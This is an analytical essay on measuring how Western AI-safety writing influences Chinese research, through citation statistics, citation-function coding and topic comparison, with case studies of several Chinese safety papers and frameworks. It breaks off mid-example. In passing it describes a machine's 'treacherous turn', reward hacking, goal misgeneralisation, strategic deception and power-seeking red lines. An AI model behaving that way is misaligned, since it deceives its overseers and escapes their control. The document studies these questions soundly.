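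One of their examples, closer to safety, is a dataset of video recordings that Duke University withdrew because its researchers had filmed students without consent. Researchers in China went on using it, and Zhao and colleagues list several of the resulting papers. They argue that American researchers had never involved their Chinese colleagues in the discussion about such datasets, so nobody knows whether the ethical argument would have persuaded them. A citation count would record the Chinese papers' use of American research, but not the failure of the American objection to spread with the data.

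### Home preference in the rest of science

Whether 2.8 is high depends on how strongly scientists elsewhere prefer to cite work from their own country. Nearly all do to some extent. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) reports a significant preference in 71 countries in 2017, including the 49 most productive. Researchers disagree about whether China's preference is unusually strong.

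In *Paper Tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024) studied 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals in science, engineering and medicine published between 2000 and 2021, along with about 202 million citations to them. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States. To correct for size, they subtracted each country's share of world publications from its share of home citations. This left China with an excess of 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, and the United States with 15.9. China also had the largest excess in 18 of the 20 fields they examined.

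Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used about 45 million publications from Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and randomly shuffled the references between papers to estimate how often papers would cite work from their own country by chance. Each paper kept its number of references, its number of citations and the publication years of the works it cited. They then divided the actual share of home citations by the average share across ten shuffles. China's ratio was always above 1, but it had been falling for about 15 years. For citations received, it was low compared with the ratios of the other four countries they studied (the United States, Britain, Germany and India).

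Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice between subtracting and dividing. The table below applies both methods, and an odds ratio, to Qiu and colleagues' figures. This odds ratio compares home citations with citations from all other countries combined, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.8 for NeurIPS.

| Country | Home share of citations received | Share of world publications | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
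|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 15 | about 20 |

China has by far the largest home preference if we correct for size by subtracting, but India and Iran rank above it if we divide. The United States comes last on all three measures, so China's preference looks stronger than America's in these data, but it is less clear that China's is the strongest in the world.

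The choice of method also affects the trend. If a growing country's expected share of home citations rises from 5% to 20% while its actual share rises from 20% to 50%, its home preference doubles by subtraction, from 15 points to 30, but falls by division, from 4 to 2.5. The odds ratio falls only slightly, from about 4.8 to 4. Because Chinese output has grown enormously, subtraction will tend to make China look more insular over time and division less so. *The increasing fragmentation of global science*, which uses its own measure, reports that China's home preference declined from 2004 to 2010 and then jumped. Whether China has become more or less insular is not yet settled.

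Neither size correction accounts for differences between fields. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for each field's citation habits. By 2021 China published 45% of the articles in leading materials-science journals, so a Chinese materials scientist who cited only the most relevant work would still cite a lot of Chinese research.

The choice of which citations to count matters more for measuring Western influence. The 57.2% and the 42.3 points describe citations that Chinese papers receive, so they show who uses Chinese research. Western influence on China would appear in the references that Chinese papers give, where the split between Chinese and foreign work can be quite different. If foreigners overlook Chinese papers, most of the citations those papers receive will come from China, even if the papers cite a lot of foreign work.

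Some evidence suggests that this happens. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues also measured references given, and found China's home preference to be about average. In a study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that American researchers cited articles by Chinese scientists 28% less than articles by scientists from other countries, after controlling for quality. Only Chinese chemists with unusually deep American networks could make up some of the difference. So Chinese scientists in general seem to use foreign work about as readily as scientists elsewhere do, while foreign scientists seem to make too little use of Chinese work.

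Not every home citation reflects close reading, however. Qiu and colleagues took articles by 751 leading chemists working outside the United States and checked whether the papers that cited them were on related topics. In countries with little home preference, citations from home were more likely than foreign ones to come from related work. For China, they found no reliable difference. They suggest that some Chinese authors cite influential colleagues for strategic reasons, but say that explaining this behaviour is beyond their paper's scope.

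This affects how to read rankings of highly cited research. Hung reports that China has recently held the largest share of high-impact AI publications, which he treats as a proxy for influence. He defines impact by how many citations a paper has for its age, regardless of where they came from. Deng and colleagues quote a Japanese government institute's finding that 62% of the citations to China's top-cited articles came from within China, against 24% for America's. Those figures cover all of science and are from 2022, but if AI is at all similar, China's lead reflects influence inside China more than outside it.

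### The imitation hypothesis

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that Chinese AI research has come to resemble American AI research through imitation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell introduced the term "mimetic isomorphism" in 1983 for organisations that grow alike by copying one another, and Min and colleagues apply it to countries. In their account, a latecomer copies the leader's topics, institutions and policies until it has caught up, and may then diverge.

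Min and colleagues' most direct test uses 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They compared the keywords of papers written entirely in China with those of papers written entirely in the United States, and matched each year of American work to the most similar year of Chinese work. For American work from 2000 to 2009, the closest match came on average 5.6 years later. The longest delay was nine years, between American work from 2007 and Chinese work from 2016. The delay fell to five years for American work from 2010 and one year for 2015, and had disappeared by 2018. They conclude that China may now be on an independent path.

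The data on this delay stop in 2019, so the measured delay had to shrink towards the end whether or not China was catching up. American work from 2015 could show a delay of four years at most, and work from 2018 only one. Still, *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) found a similar pattern in another database. In the 2000s the mix of topics in Chinese research was closer to that of American research in the 1990s than to that of American research at the time, and after 2010 the two countries' mixes became similar. China probably did catch up, but the evidence for the 2018 date is weak.

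It is harder to establish whether China caught up by imitating. Chinese researchers would lag if they were copying American papers, but they would also lag if they had started later, with less money and fewer computers, and had worked through the same problems in roughly the same order. Ish and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of two closely linked communities that affect each other's development, which is a different claim from one side copying the other.

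Min and colleagues also treat the two countries' convergence in the number of papers, their quality and the variety of foreign partners as evidence of imitation. But a country that trains many more scientists and pays them better will converge on all three without copying anyone. It is hard to see what Chinese success would have counted against the hypothesis.

Citations could help decide between the explanations. If Chinese researchers took their topics from American papers, the first Chinese papers on a topic should cite the American papers from several years before more than comparable papers do. Min and colleagues report only where each country's citations came from overall. Each country received more citations from itself than from any other country. At most half the citations to Chinese AI papers came from abroad, compared with more than half for American papers. Min and colleagues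 did not connect the citations to the delay in topics, so their evidence for imitation is still only that Chinese topics resemble earlier American ones.

### Building a table for AI safety

None of these studies separates AI safety from the rest of AI, and there may be no published citation table that does. Someone could build one from Semantic Scholar or from OpenAlex, an open database that covers more than 245 million papers and other research outputs.

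The rows should hold Chinese and Western safety papers, taken from both a broad and a narrow corpus. They should also include a random sample of Chinese AI papers on other subjects, since the claim is about Chinese AI research as a whole. References to safety papers and references to other AI papers need separate columns. Otherwise, every Chinese safety paper that cites an American paper on image classification would count as evidence that Western safety writing is influential.

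Matching papers to the database is fairly easy. Rungta and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for each paper by its identifier, or by its title if that failed. They accepted titles that were more than 85% similar and checked the rest by hand, matching 98.6% of their papers.

Finding the authors' countries is much harder. Hung notes that OpenAlex has institutional affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications. Rungta and colleagues wrote a program that read affiliations from the papers themselves. When they checked 1,000 papers by hand, the program had the countries exactly right for 84.5%. It would be sensible to use OpenAlex first, read the remaining affiliations from the papers, and check the most-cited works by hand, since a few dozen works probably account for a large share of the citations and mistakes about them would distort the results most. Dropping papers with no affiliation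 would repeat the main weakness of the NeurIPS study, in which the missing papers were probably more often American than the rest.

The analysis should keep company laboratories, with their locations checked by hand. Papers with authors in several countries can be split among those countries, following Qiu and colleagues. If a paper lists two Chinese addresses, one American and one British, it counts as half Chinese, a quarter American and a quarter British. A citation to it from a wholly Chinese paper then adds 0.5 to the cell for Chinese citations of Chinese work and 0.25 to the cell for Chinese citations of American work. Repeating the calculation without joint papers would show how much they affect the results.

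Citation databases often miss influential books and blog posts, so someone would also have to search the reference lists for their titles. The count should exclude self-citations, because they inflate home preference in every country. Self-citations are harder to identify for Chinese authors, many of whom have the same name in the Latin alphabet.

The researcher then needs a denominator, which for each citing paper should include only safety papers that had already appeared, preferably only those on the same topic. The shuffling method of Deng and colleagues would work well here if it swapped references only with others from the same year and topic. A safety corpus is small enough to shuffle thousands of times instead of ten.

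Even one year of the narrow corpus should contain enough citations for a useful odds ratio. Concordia AI's average of 18 Chinese papers a month in 2024 comes to about 216 papers. If each cites about five Chinese or American safety papers, that gives roughly 1,000 references. Suppose American papers supply a similar number. If these references divided in the same proportions as at NeurIPS, the odds ratio would be 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 3.5. The true interval would be somewhat wider because references in the same paper are not independent, so the researcher should resample whole papers rather than individual references. One year would not be enough to compare laboratories or narrow topics.

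Papers in Chinese need a separate table, which could be the larger one. In 2019, Ish and colleagues searched for "machine learning" and found 4,365 articles from China in Scopus, an international database, and 10,733 results for the Chinese term in CNKI.

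## Reading what the cited work is used for

A count of Chinese citations of Western safety writing gives every reference the same weight. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which sets out Zhou Bowen's proposal in full, lists 103 references. Two of them are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the American company tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a well-known Western argument about loss of control. Yang and colleagues build part of their proposal on Anthropic's policy, but they cite Carlsmith only in a group of four references, after a complaint that defences against various attacks are poorly coordinated, and use none of his argument there.

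Someone has to read the text around each reference to tell whether the cited work influenced the paper or was cited only as a courtesy. They should record the reference's citation function, which is the purpose it serves in the citing paper.

### A coding scheme

Six functions cover most cases.

| Function | What the citing authors do with the earlier work | Level of influence it can support |
|---|---|---|
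| Problem | Take from it the question they try to answer | Agenda |
| Method | Apply or adapt its technique | Use |
| Data | Train or test with its dataset, benchmark, software or model | Use |
| Framework | Organise their own argument with its categories | Use, sometimes agenda |
| Contrast | Disagree with it, or compare their results with it | Awareness |
| Background | Mention it as context, as an example or in a list | Awareness at most |

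Conduct does not appear in the table, because a reference in a paper can't show what a company built or released.

A coder who is unsure whether a reference is background can imagine the paper without the cited work. The reference is background if a sentence would lose only its footnote, and more than background if the authors would have needed another technique or another way to divide up the subject. Coders should classify each mention separately, since authors may take a problem from a book on one page and disagree with the book on another. A summary can then record the most substantial use of each reference.

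Some references don't support the sentence they are attached to. For example, Yang and colleagues cite a paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. That paper is about a different attack, extracting training data from a finished model. Coders should mark such mismatches because they cast doubt even on whether the citing researchers were aware of what the cited work says.

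### Two coders and a measure of agreement

Readers will disagree about some of these codes, so at least two people should apply them. They first write down the rules and test them on about 50 mentions from papers outside the sample, then rewrite any rule that didn't work. Next they code a new set of mentions independently. All the coders should read Chinese, because a translation can hide a borrowed phrase. If possible, someone else should remove the names and countries of the cited authors before this coding starts, since a coder who expects Western influence may see a framework where a colleague sees a passing mention. Afterwards the coders discuss their disagreements, agree on final codes, and publish both the original and final codes.

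The percentage of mentions on which they agree makes the coding look more reliable than it is, because most references are background. Suppose each coder labels 60% of mentions as background, 16% as method and 6% as each of the other four functions. Even if they handed out these labels at random, they would agree on 0.60² + 0.16² + 4 × 0.06² = 0.40, or 40% of mentions. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

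kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the coders agree on 80% of mentions and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. This means they achieved two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers often accept a kappa above about 0.6, though that threshold is only a convention.

With 100 mentions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.54 to 0.80. With 23 mentions, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.94, so a single short paper can't show whether a coding scheme is reliable.

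Which codes the coders confuse also matters. Confusing method with data hardly affects a conclusion about influence, because both indicate use. But if one coder repeatedly codes citations as framework that the other codes as background, they disagree about whether there was any influence beyond awareness, and an acceptable kappa could hide that disagreement.

### The 2021 paper on general AI

In 2021 Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and four colleagues published "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Logogram describes as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks rather than just one. The table below sorts the paper's 23 references by where their authors or publishers were based and by the most substantial use the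 paper makes of each.

| Function | Chinese | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 0 | 0 |
| Method | 3 | 1 |
| Data | 0 | 0 |
| Framework | 0 | 2 |
| Contrast | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

These codes come from a single reading, and a second coder would probably change a few. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is coded as a framework, but it also supplies a problem. The only Chinese work coded as a contrast is an article by the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, which the authors cite for the view that researchers should not actively pursue AGI. They plan for AGI anyway but never argue with him directly, so the article could also reasonably be coded as background.

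Both of the paper's frameworks are Western, even though a plain count of its references makes it look mainly reliant on Chinese work. Three of its four methods come from Huang's own earlier publications on brain-like computers and the "superbrain". Most of the other Chinese references supply context, such as a survey of fake-video detection or statistics on rocket failures.

The three Western safety texts in the list serve quite different purposes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears once, as an example of foreign interest in the subject. Huang and his co-authors attribute it to OpenAI, although three of its six authors, including Amodei and Olah, were at Google Brain. They organise their discussion of what AI might become capable of around an image from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The image, which originated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows human abilities as a landscape and computers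 as a rising sea.

*Superintelligence* is the only source they cite more than once. They cite it five times, including for the "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. It also gives them four ways to choose a machine's motives:

- Direct specification: people write down the rules or goals.
- Domesticity: people give the machine modest ambitions, so that it limits its own activity.
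- Augmentation: people start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.
- Indirect normativity: people specify a process by which the machine works out what it ought to value.

Even five citations understate how much the paper draws on Bostrom. Its section on AI behaviour, which has no references, treats people as principals and AGI as their agent, and warns that good behaviour in early tests is little evidence of later reliability. Both points are in Bostrom's chapter on control. The paper's passage on human values moves from evolutionary methods to reinforcement learning to the way people accumulate values, much as his chapter on that subject does. The paper also repeats his remark that nobody could write a table covering every situation. It cites Huang's 2015 newspaper article for the argument that only an emulated brain could acquire values as people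 do, so a citation count would credit Huang, though Bostrom had made the same argument a year earlier.

Knowing the source also helps explain an oddity in the paper. Logogram complains that the authors call evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to human values, then turn abruptly to the difficulty of reproducing human values without emulating a whole brain. Bostrom discusses these as separate proposals, each with its own problems. The Chinese authors seem to have condensed his chapter so much that the proposals run together. They also changed his verdict on evolutionary methods, which he considered unpromising.

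They differ from Bostrom most clearly on consciousness. One of their three sources of risk is the uncontrollability of "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识), and they connect much of the danger to the moment when AGI becomes conscious. In Bostrom's argument, a machine with a badly chosen goal and enough ability is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Logogram finds the paper's use of the word confused, because in one place consciousness is something for developers to pursue through better learning methods, and elsewhere it is what lets a machine escape control.

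Huang and his co-authors recommend modelling AGI on the structure of the human brain, partly because they expect this to make AGI easier to understand. Their account of brain emulation draws on Bostrom's book, including its three stages of scanning, translation and simulation. But their recommendation goes against his advice, since he feared that loosely brain-inspired AI would be among the more dangerous kinds.

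Logogram also notes that the paper's three sources of risk (models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable consciousness) roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. The paper's reference list contains no source for that division, so the resemblance doesn't show that the paper drew on it.

Huang and his co-authors say openly that China was behind on AGI safety: "there is a gap between China and the international frontier of progress". They write that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe, and they recommend following international discussions more closely. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work as part of a study meant to advise on strategy, and researchers writing such studies have an incentive to find gaps that need filling. Even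 so, the admission fits the way they used Bostrom.

### The Peking University survey

Gao Wen is also the last of 24 authors on *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a much larger work published two years later. It surveys the whole field of alignment and has been revised several times since. Sixteen authors were at Peking University, and the other eight included researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, along with Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. The survey therefore belongs with the joint papers rather than the purely Chinese ones.

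The problems in the introduction come almost entirely from Western safety research. Ji and colleagues sort most alignment failures into two kinds. In *reward hacking*, for which they draw on "Concrete Problems", among others, a system earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their example comes from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

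They use an argument by Richard Ngo, a British researcher, to explain the larger danger. It has four steps: people may build superintelligent systems, those systems may pursue large-scale goals, the goals may conflict with human intentions, and people may then lose control of their future. "Autonomous consciousness" is not one of the steps. The 2021 paper cites "Concrete Problems" as background, whereas this paper uses it to help define the subject, but a table of counts would show one citation from each.

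The survey's main original contribution is its organisation. Ji and colleagues propose four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They divide the research into a cycle of *forward alignment* (training systems to behave as intended) and *backward alignment* (checking whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly). Most of these ideas already existed, but if later papers cite the arrangement as a framework, Peking University gets the credit.

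The number of Western references in this survey is weak evidence of influence, because a survey has to cover the existing field, and in 2023 most alignment research was Western. Its very long bibliography could also dominate a small corpus. A researcher should count surveys separately, then check whether the same group's experimental papers address the problems the survey describes.

A smaller difficulty is that the survey is cited under two titles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), on training models to follow written principles, lists it as "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey" instead of "A Comprehensive Survey". A database that treats the two titles as separate works will split the survey's citations between them.

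### The AI-45° Law

The 2024 paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory is easier to code, because Yang and colleagues usually say where their main ideas come from. On a graph of capability against safety, they place "red lines" in the region where capability far exceeds safety. The red lines cover five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves without permission, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. All five come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so coding them as a purely Western framework would be misleading.

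Yang and colleagues also propose a "yellow line" that gives warning before a system reaches a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safeguards. They intend this to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's policy. This is the clearest case in the paper of a Chinese laboratory using a Western company's safety framework, and the evidence for it is Yang and colleagues' own statement.

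The paper's other main idea, a "causal ladder" of safety techniques, comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about causes: which things occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. Yang and colleagues treat these as rungs and assign a group of techniques to each. On the lowest rung, developers train a model on examples of good answers; on the middle rung, people correct the model or alter its internal workings; and on the highest, the model reflects on its own decisions and the alternatives. The paper uses Pearl's work as a framework, and that work is Western, but it isn't AI-safety writing.

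Logogram is sceptical of the ladder. The paper puts machine unlearning, which removes the effects of particular training data, on the lowest rung and reinforcement learning from human feedback on the middle one, although both often work by fine-tuning a model away from unwanted behaviour. Some entries, such as understanding a model's internal mechanisms, are still research goals rather than reliable tools. Logogram concludes that the ladder identifies helpful areas of research but doesn't give a detailed plan.

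Logogram also finds echoes of Western ideas in two parts of the paper. Its "value reflection", in which a model keeps improving its understanding of human preferences, resembles both Anthropic's Constitutional AI and Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Its emphasis on world models, which let a system predict the effects of its actions, resembles a Western proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". Neither passage cites the work it resembles. Yang and colleagues cite Constitutional AI on the middle rung, for training with feedback from another AI, and guaranteed safe AI in connection with warning thresholds. For world models they cite older machine-learning research. They evidently knew of both safety papers, but the citations don't show that either paper inspired the similar passage.

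The METR post that Logogram suggested as a possible source for the 45° graph isn't among the 103 references. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, since academics often don't cite blog posts and Zhou could have seen the graph without mentioning it to his co-authors.

At least 14 of the references were written or co-written by one of the paper's four authors. Five of these are cited as background, in a group of six references about safety guardrails. The group is cited for the criticism that guardrails often make systems less flexible or less usable.

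### The Shanghai risk management framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea of red and yellow lines into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered as a model for other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that, under the framework, a developer adds protection and oversight as a model approaches a yellow line, and that crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

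Western organisations had published similar documents well before this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI released their policies and METR wrote a primer on the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and lists their shared features, including capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model needs new safeguards. So testing for dangerous abilities and responding when a model reaches a threshold was already a familiar approach.

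The framework's six stages are harder to attribute. AI45Lab's *Publications* page lists them as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the French organisation SaferAI published five months before the Shanghai document, has a similar sequence and nearly the same title. But SaferAI said it aimed to bring established risk management into AI. Engineers in other industries have long used stages like these, so both groups could have started from the same standards.

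Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western. It assesses each danger by its combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability (E-T-C). For a biological weapon, for example, an analyst would ask whether anyone monitors the model's use, who might want such a weapon, and whether the model can help them with the laboratory work. Security analysts have asked questions like these for decades, but the E-T-C formula seems to be the framework's own.

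| Part of the Shanghai framework | Nearest earlier work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lines | Anthropic's policy | Yang and colleagues name it as something they extend |
| Red lines | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yang and colleagues name it as their source |
| Six stages | General risk management; SaferAI | Resemblance only |
| Tests of dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both American | The framework prescribes them |
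| Software for testing AI agents | Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute | The laboratory ran its tests with it |
| Software for testing general abilities | OpenCompass, a Chinese platform | The laboratory ran its tests with it |
| E-T-C analysis | No specific source known | Apparently new |

The evidence is strongest for the tools, since anyone who uses Inspect has taken it from the British institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* mentions the software along with a comment by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the Shanghai study had moved closer to British and American work in its methods and the risks it covered. Before this, according to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had done little on risks such as strategic deception. British and American work therefore seems to have influenced which risks the laboratory studied as well as which tools it used, although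 the laboratory relied on Chinese software for most of its tests of general ability.

There is less evidence of influence on conduct. The framework requires developers to suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone, but Shanghai AI Lab found no such model in the 2025 study, so the requirement did not apply. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the study in February 2026 under the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, so automated citation matching could also confuse the two versions.

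### Chinese work from 2026

By 2026 the Shanghai framework had itself become a source for other Chinese documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the second version of the Shanghai framework for models whose weights anyone can download, and keeps the six stages and the coloured lines. Concordia AI wrote the new document with Z.ai, the company that delayed releasing GLM-5.3.

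Most of the new material responds to a practical difficulty. Many of the Shanghai procedures assume that a developer can monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but after an open release the developer can do neither. Tse and colleagues therefore identify and replace the procedures that rely on monitoring or withdrawal. They also call for more cautious thresholds before release and add a fourth element, societal resilience, to E-T-C. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse.

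The document cited as a framework here is Chinese, and a coder should record it that way. But the yellow lines trace back through the 2024 paper to Anthropic's policy. As Chinese researchers accumulate standard references of their own, citation tables will miss this kind of indirect influence, so a fall in references to Western work won't necessarily mean a fall in influence. To catch it, coders should follow each framework and method citation back at least one step.

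AgentDoG is a monitor for AI agents from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its developers built versions on both Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, and claim that it diagnoses unsafe behaviour better than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Under the scheme, Llama counts as data and the other two American models as contrast, but none of these links is to Western safety writing. The coding sheet, like the citation table, therefore has to keep safety work separate from other AI research.

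Western terms can also appear in places that citation coding would miss, such as author affiliations. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment among its affiliations. The Peking University survey credits "superalignment" to OpenAI, which used it for a plan to automate alignment research. The laboratory's name shows awareness of the term, but it doesn't show that the laboratory follows OpenAI's plan.

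### Western papers that use Chinese work

The same scheme also works for Western papers that cite Chinese work. Western safety researchers use Chinese data, and the best examples come from the group behind the Peking University survey. Its BeaverTails dataset contains more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled for whether and how each answer is harmful. The group also collected separate judgements of which answers were more helpful and which were less harmful, because a single score can hide a conflict between the two. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about making poison may also be the most dangerous.

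Safe RLHF, the group's training method, keeps the two apart. One model learns to predict how helpful people will find an answer (the reward), and another learns to predict how harmful it is (the cost). Training then solves:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ a chosen limit

The program subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward. It raises the penalty when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is well below the limit. The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the group first tried it on Alpaca, a Stanford model built on Meta's LLaMA. The Chinese product therefore drew on Western methods and data, and Western researchers then adopted it.

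In 2024 a team at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used test questions from BeaverTails and Safe RLHF to evaluate WildGuard, a tool for detecting harmful requests and answers. The same year Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University in Canada and his colleagues trained models on harmful answers from BeaverTails to test whether their defence could stop someone from removing a model's safeguards. Both papers used the Peking group's work as data, and neither team needed to accept the group's views on alignment to find its labels useful.

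DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has probably had a wider effect. It simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, which usually needs a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing. With GRPO, the model instead writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each one's reward with the rest:

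advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against others to the same question, to improve mathematical reasoning. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. In 2025 the French company Mistral AI used a modified version of GRPO to train its Magistral models, and the Allen Institute used GRPO for a version of OLMo 2. Both clearly used the cited work as a method. But because GRPO was introduced for mathematical reasoning, its success shows Chinese influence on Western AI research generally and is little evidence of influence on safety research.

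In these examples, Western researchers took data and methods from China, while the Chinese documents took problems, frameworks and tools from the West. The difference could be real, or it could come from comparing Chinese position papers and surveys with Western experiments, which naturally cite more data. No published study seems to code what citations are used for in either direction. A fair test would compare the same kinds of paper, for instance by coding 200 mentions from Chinese safety experiments and 200 from Western ones.

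The coders would need one more category for the Western papers, because English-language authors often cite Chinese safety documents as evidence about China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, for instance, discusses the Shanghai framework because the paper is about Chinese policy. Such references show that people outside China read Chinese safety work, but not that they use it to make their own systems safer.

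Claims of stronger influence need details. A Tsinghua University page describes the Shanghai risk study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any of them. If even one Western institute had changed its tests because of the study, that would be much better evidence of Chinese influence on Western AI safety work than another hundred background citations.

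## Comparing vocabulary and topics over time

Part of the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and his colleagues follows Bostrom's chapter on control without citing it. Anyone who counts or codes references will miss such borrowing, along with most company reports and technical standards, which tend to have short reference lists or none. The alternative is to compare which words and topics the texts contain and when Western and Chinese writers began using them. A computer can do this for thousands of documents, but the comparison measures only resemblance.

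### Counting one term at a time

An adoption curve shows the share of each year's papers that use a term. If a term became common in Western papers in 2016 and in Chinese papers in 2021, the delay would suggest that it had spread from Western to Chinese research. Shares are better than totals because both literatures are growing. Juric and colleagues counted papers up to 2019 and found that value alignment had grown suddenly from relative obscurity, but they acknowledge that the increasing number of places to publish may have biased their trends.

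The bigger difficulty is that words have several meanings. *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact* (Gerrish and Blei, 2010) analysed four decades of computational linguistics papers and found that use of "alignment" rose steeply. The term came from machine translation, where it means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. The Chinese word 对齐 has the same technical meaning, but it can also mean matching images to captions, and in Chinese technology companies it is slang for getting colleagues to agree. A graph of how often 对齐 appears would therefore begin long before anyone used the word for the goals of AI systems. Someone has to read a sample from each year and estimate what proportion of the uses concern AI safety.

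### Measuring the distance between two mixes of topics

The most common topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mix of those groups. A paper might be 70% attacks on models and 30% harmful content. The researcher chooses the number of topics and has to work out what each one is about. The researcher can then average the mixes of all the Chinese papers from one year and compare the result with the Western average.

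The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising one mix, p, would be to someone who expected another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The sum runs over all the topics, and the result is in bits. The formula also works on individual words. *Linguistic Variation and Change in 250 Years of English Scientific Writing* uses it to compare periods, then ranks the words by how much each contributes to the total. The ranking is a useful check here because two sets of papers can differ more in writing style than in subject.

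D(p‖q) usually differs from D(q‖p), and it becomes infinite if a topic appears in p but never in q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each mix with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical topic mixes to 1 for mixes with no topic in common. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* explains that it measures distance well, but only Kullback–Leibler divergence measures surprise.

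### Testing who moved first

A lead–lag test asks whether Chinese work two years on is closer to today's Western work than the reverse. It compares two distances:

JS(Chinese papers in year t + 2, Western papers in year t)

JS(Western papers in year t + 2, Chinese papers in year t)

If the first is clearly smaller, Chinese topics followed Western ones. Suppose there are only three topics, with these invented figures.

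| Invented corpus | Harmful content | Attacks on models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers, 2022 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chinese papers, 2024 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Western papers, 2022 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Western papers, 2024 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

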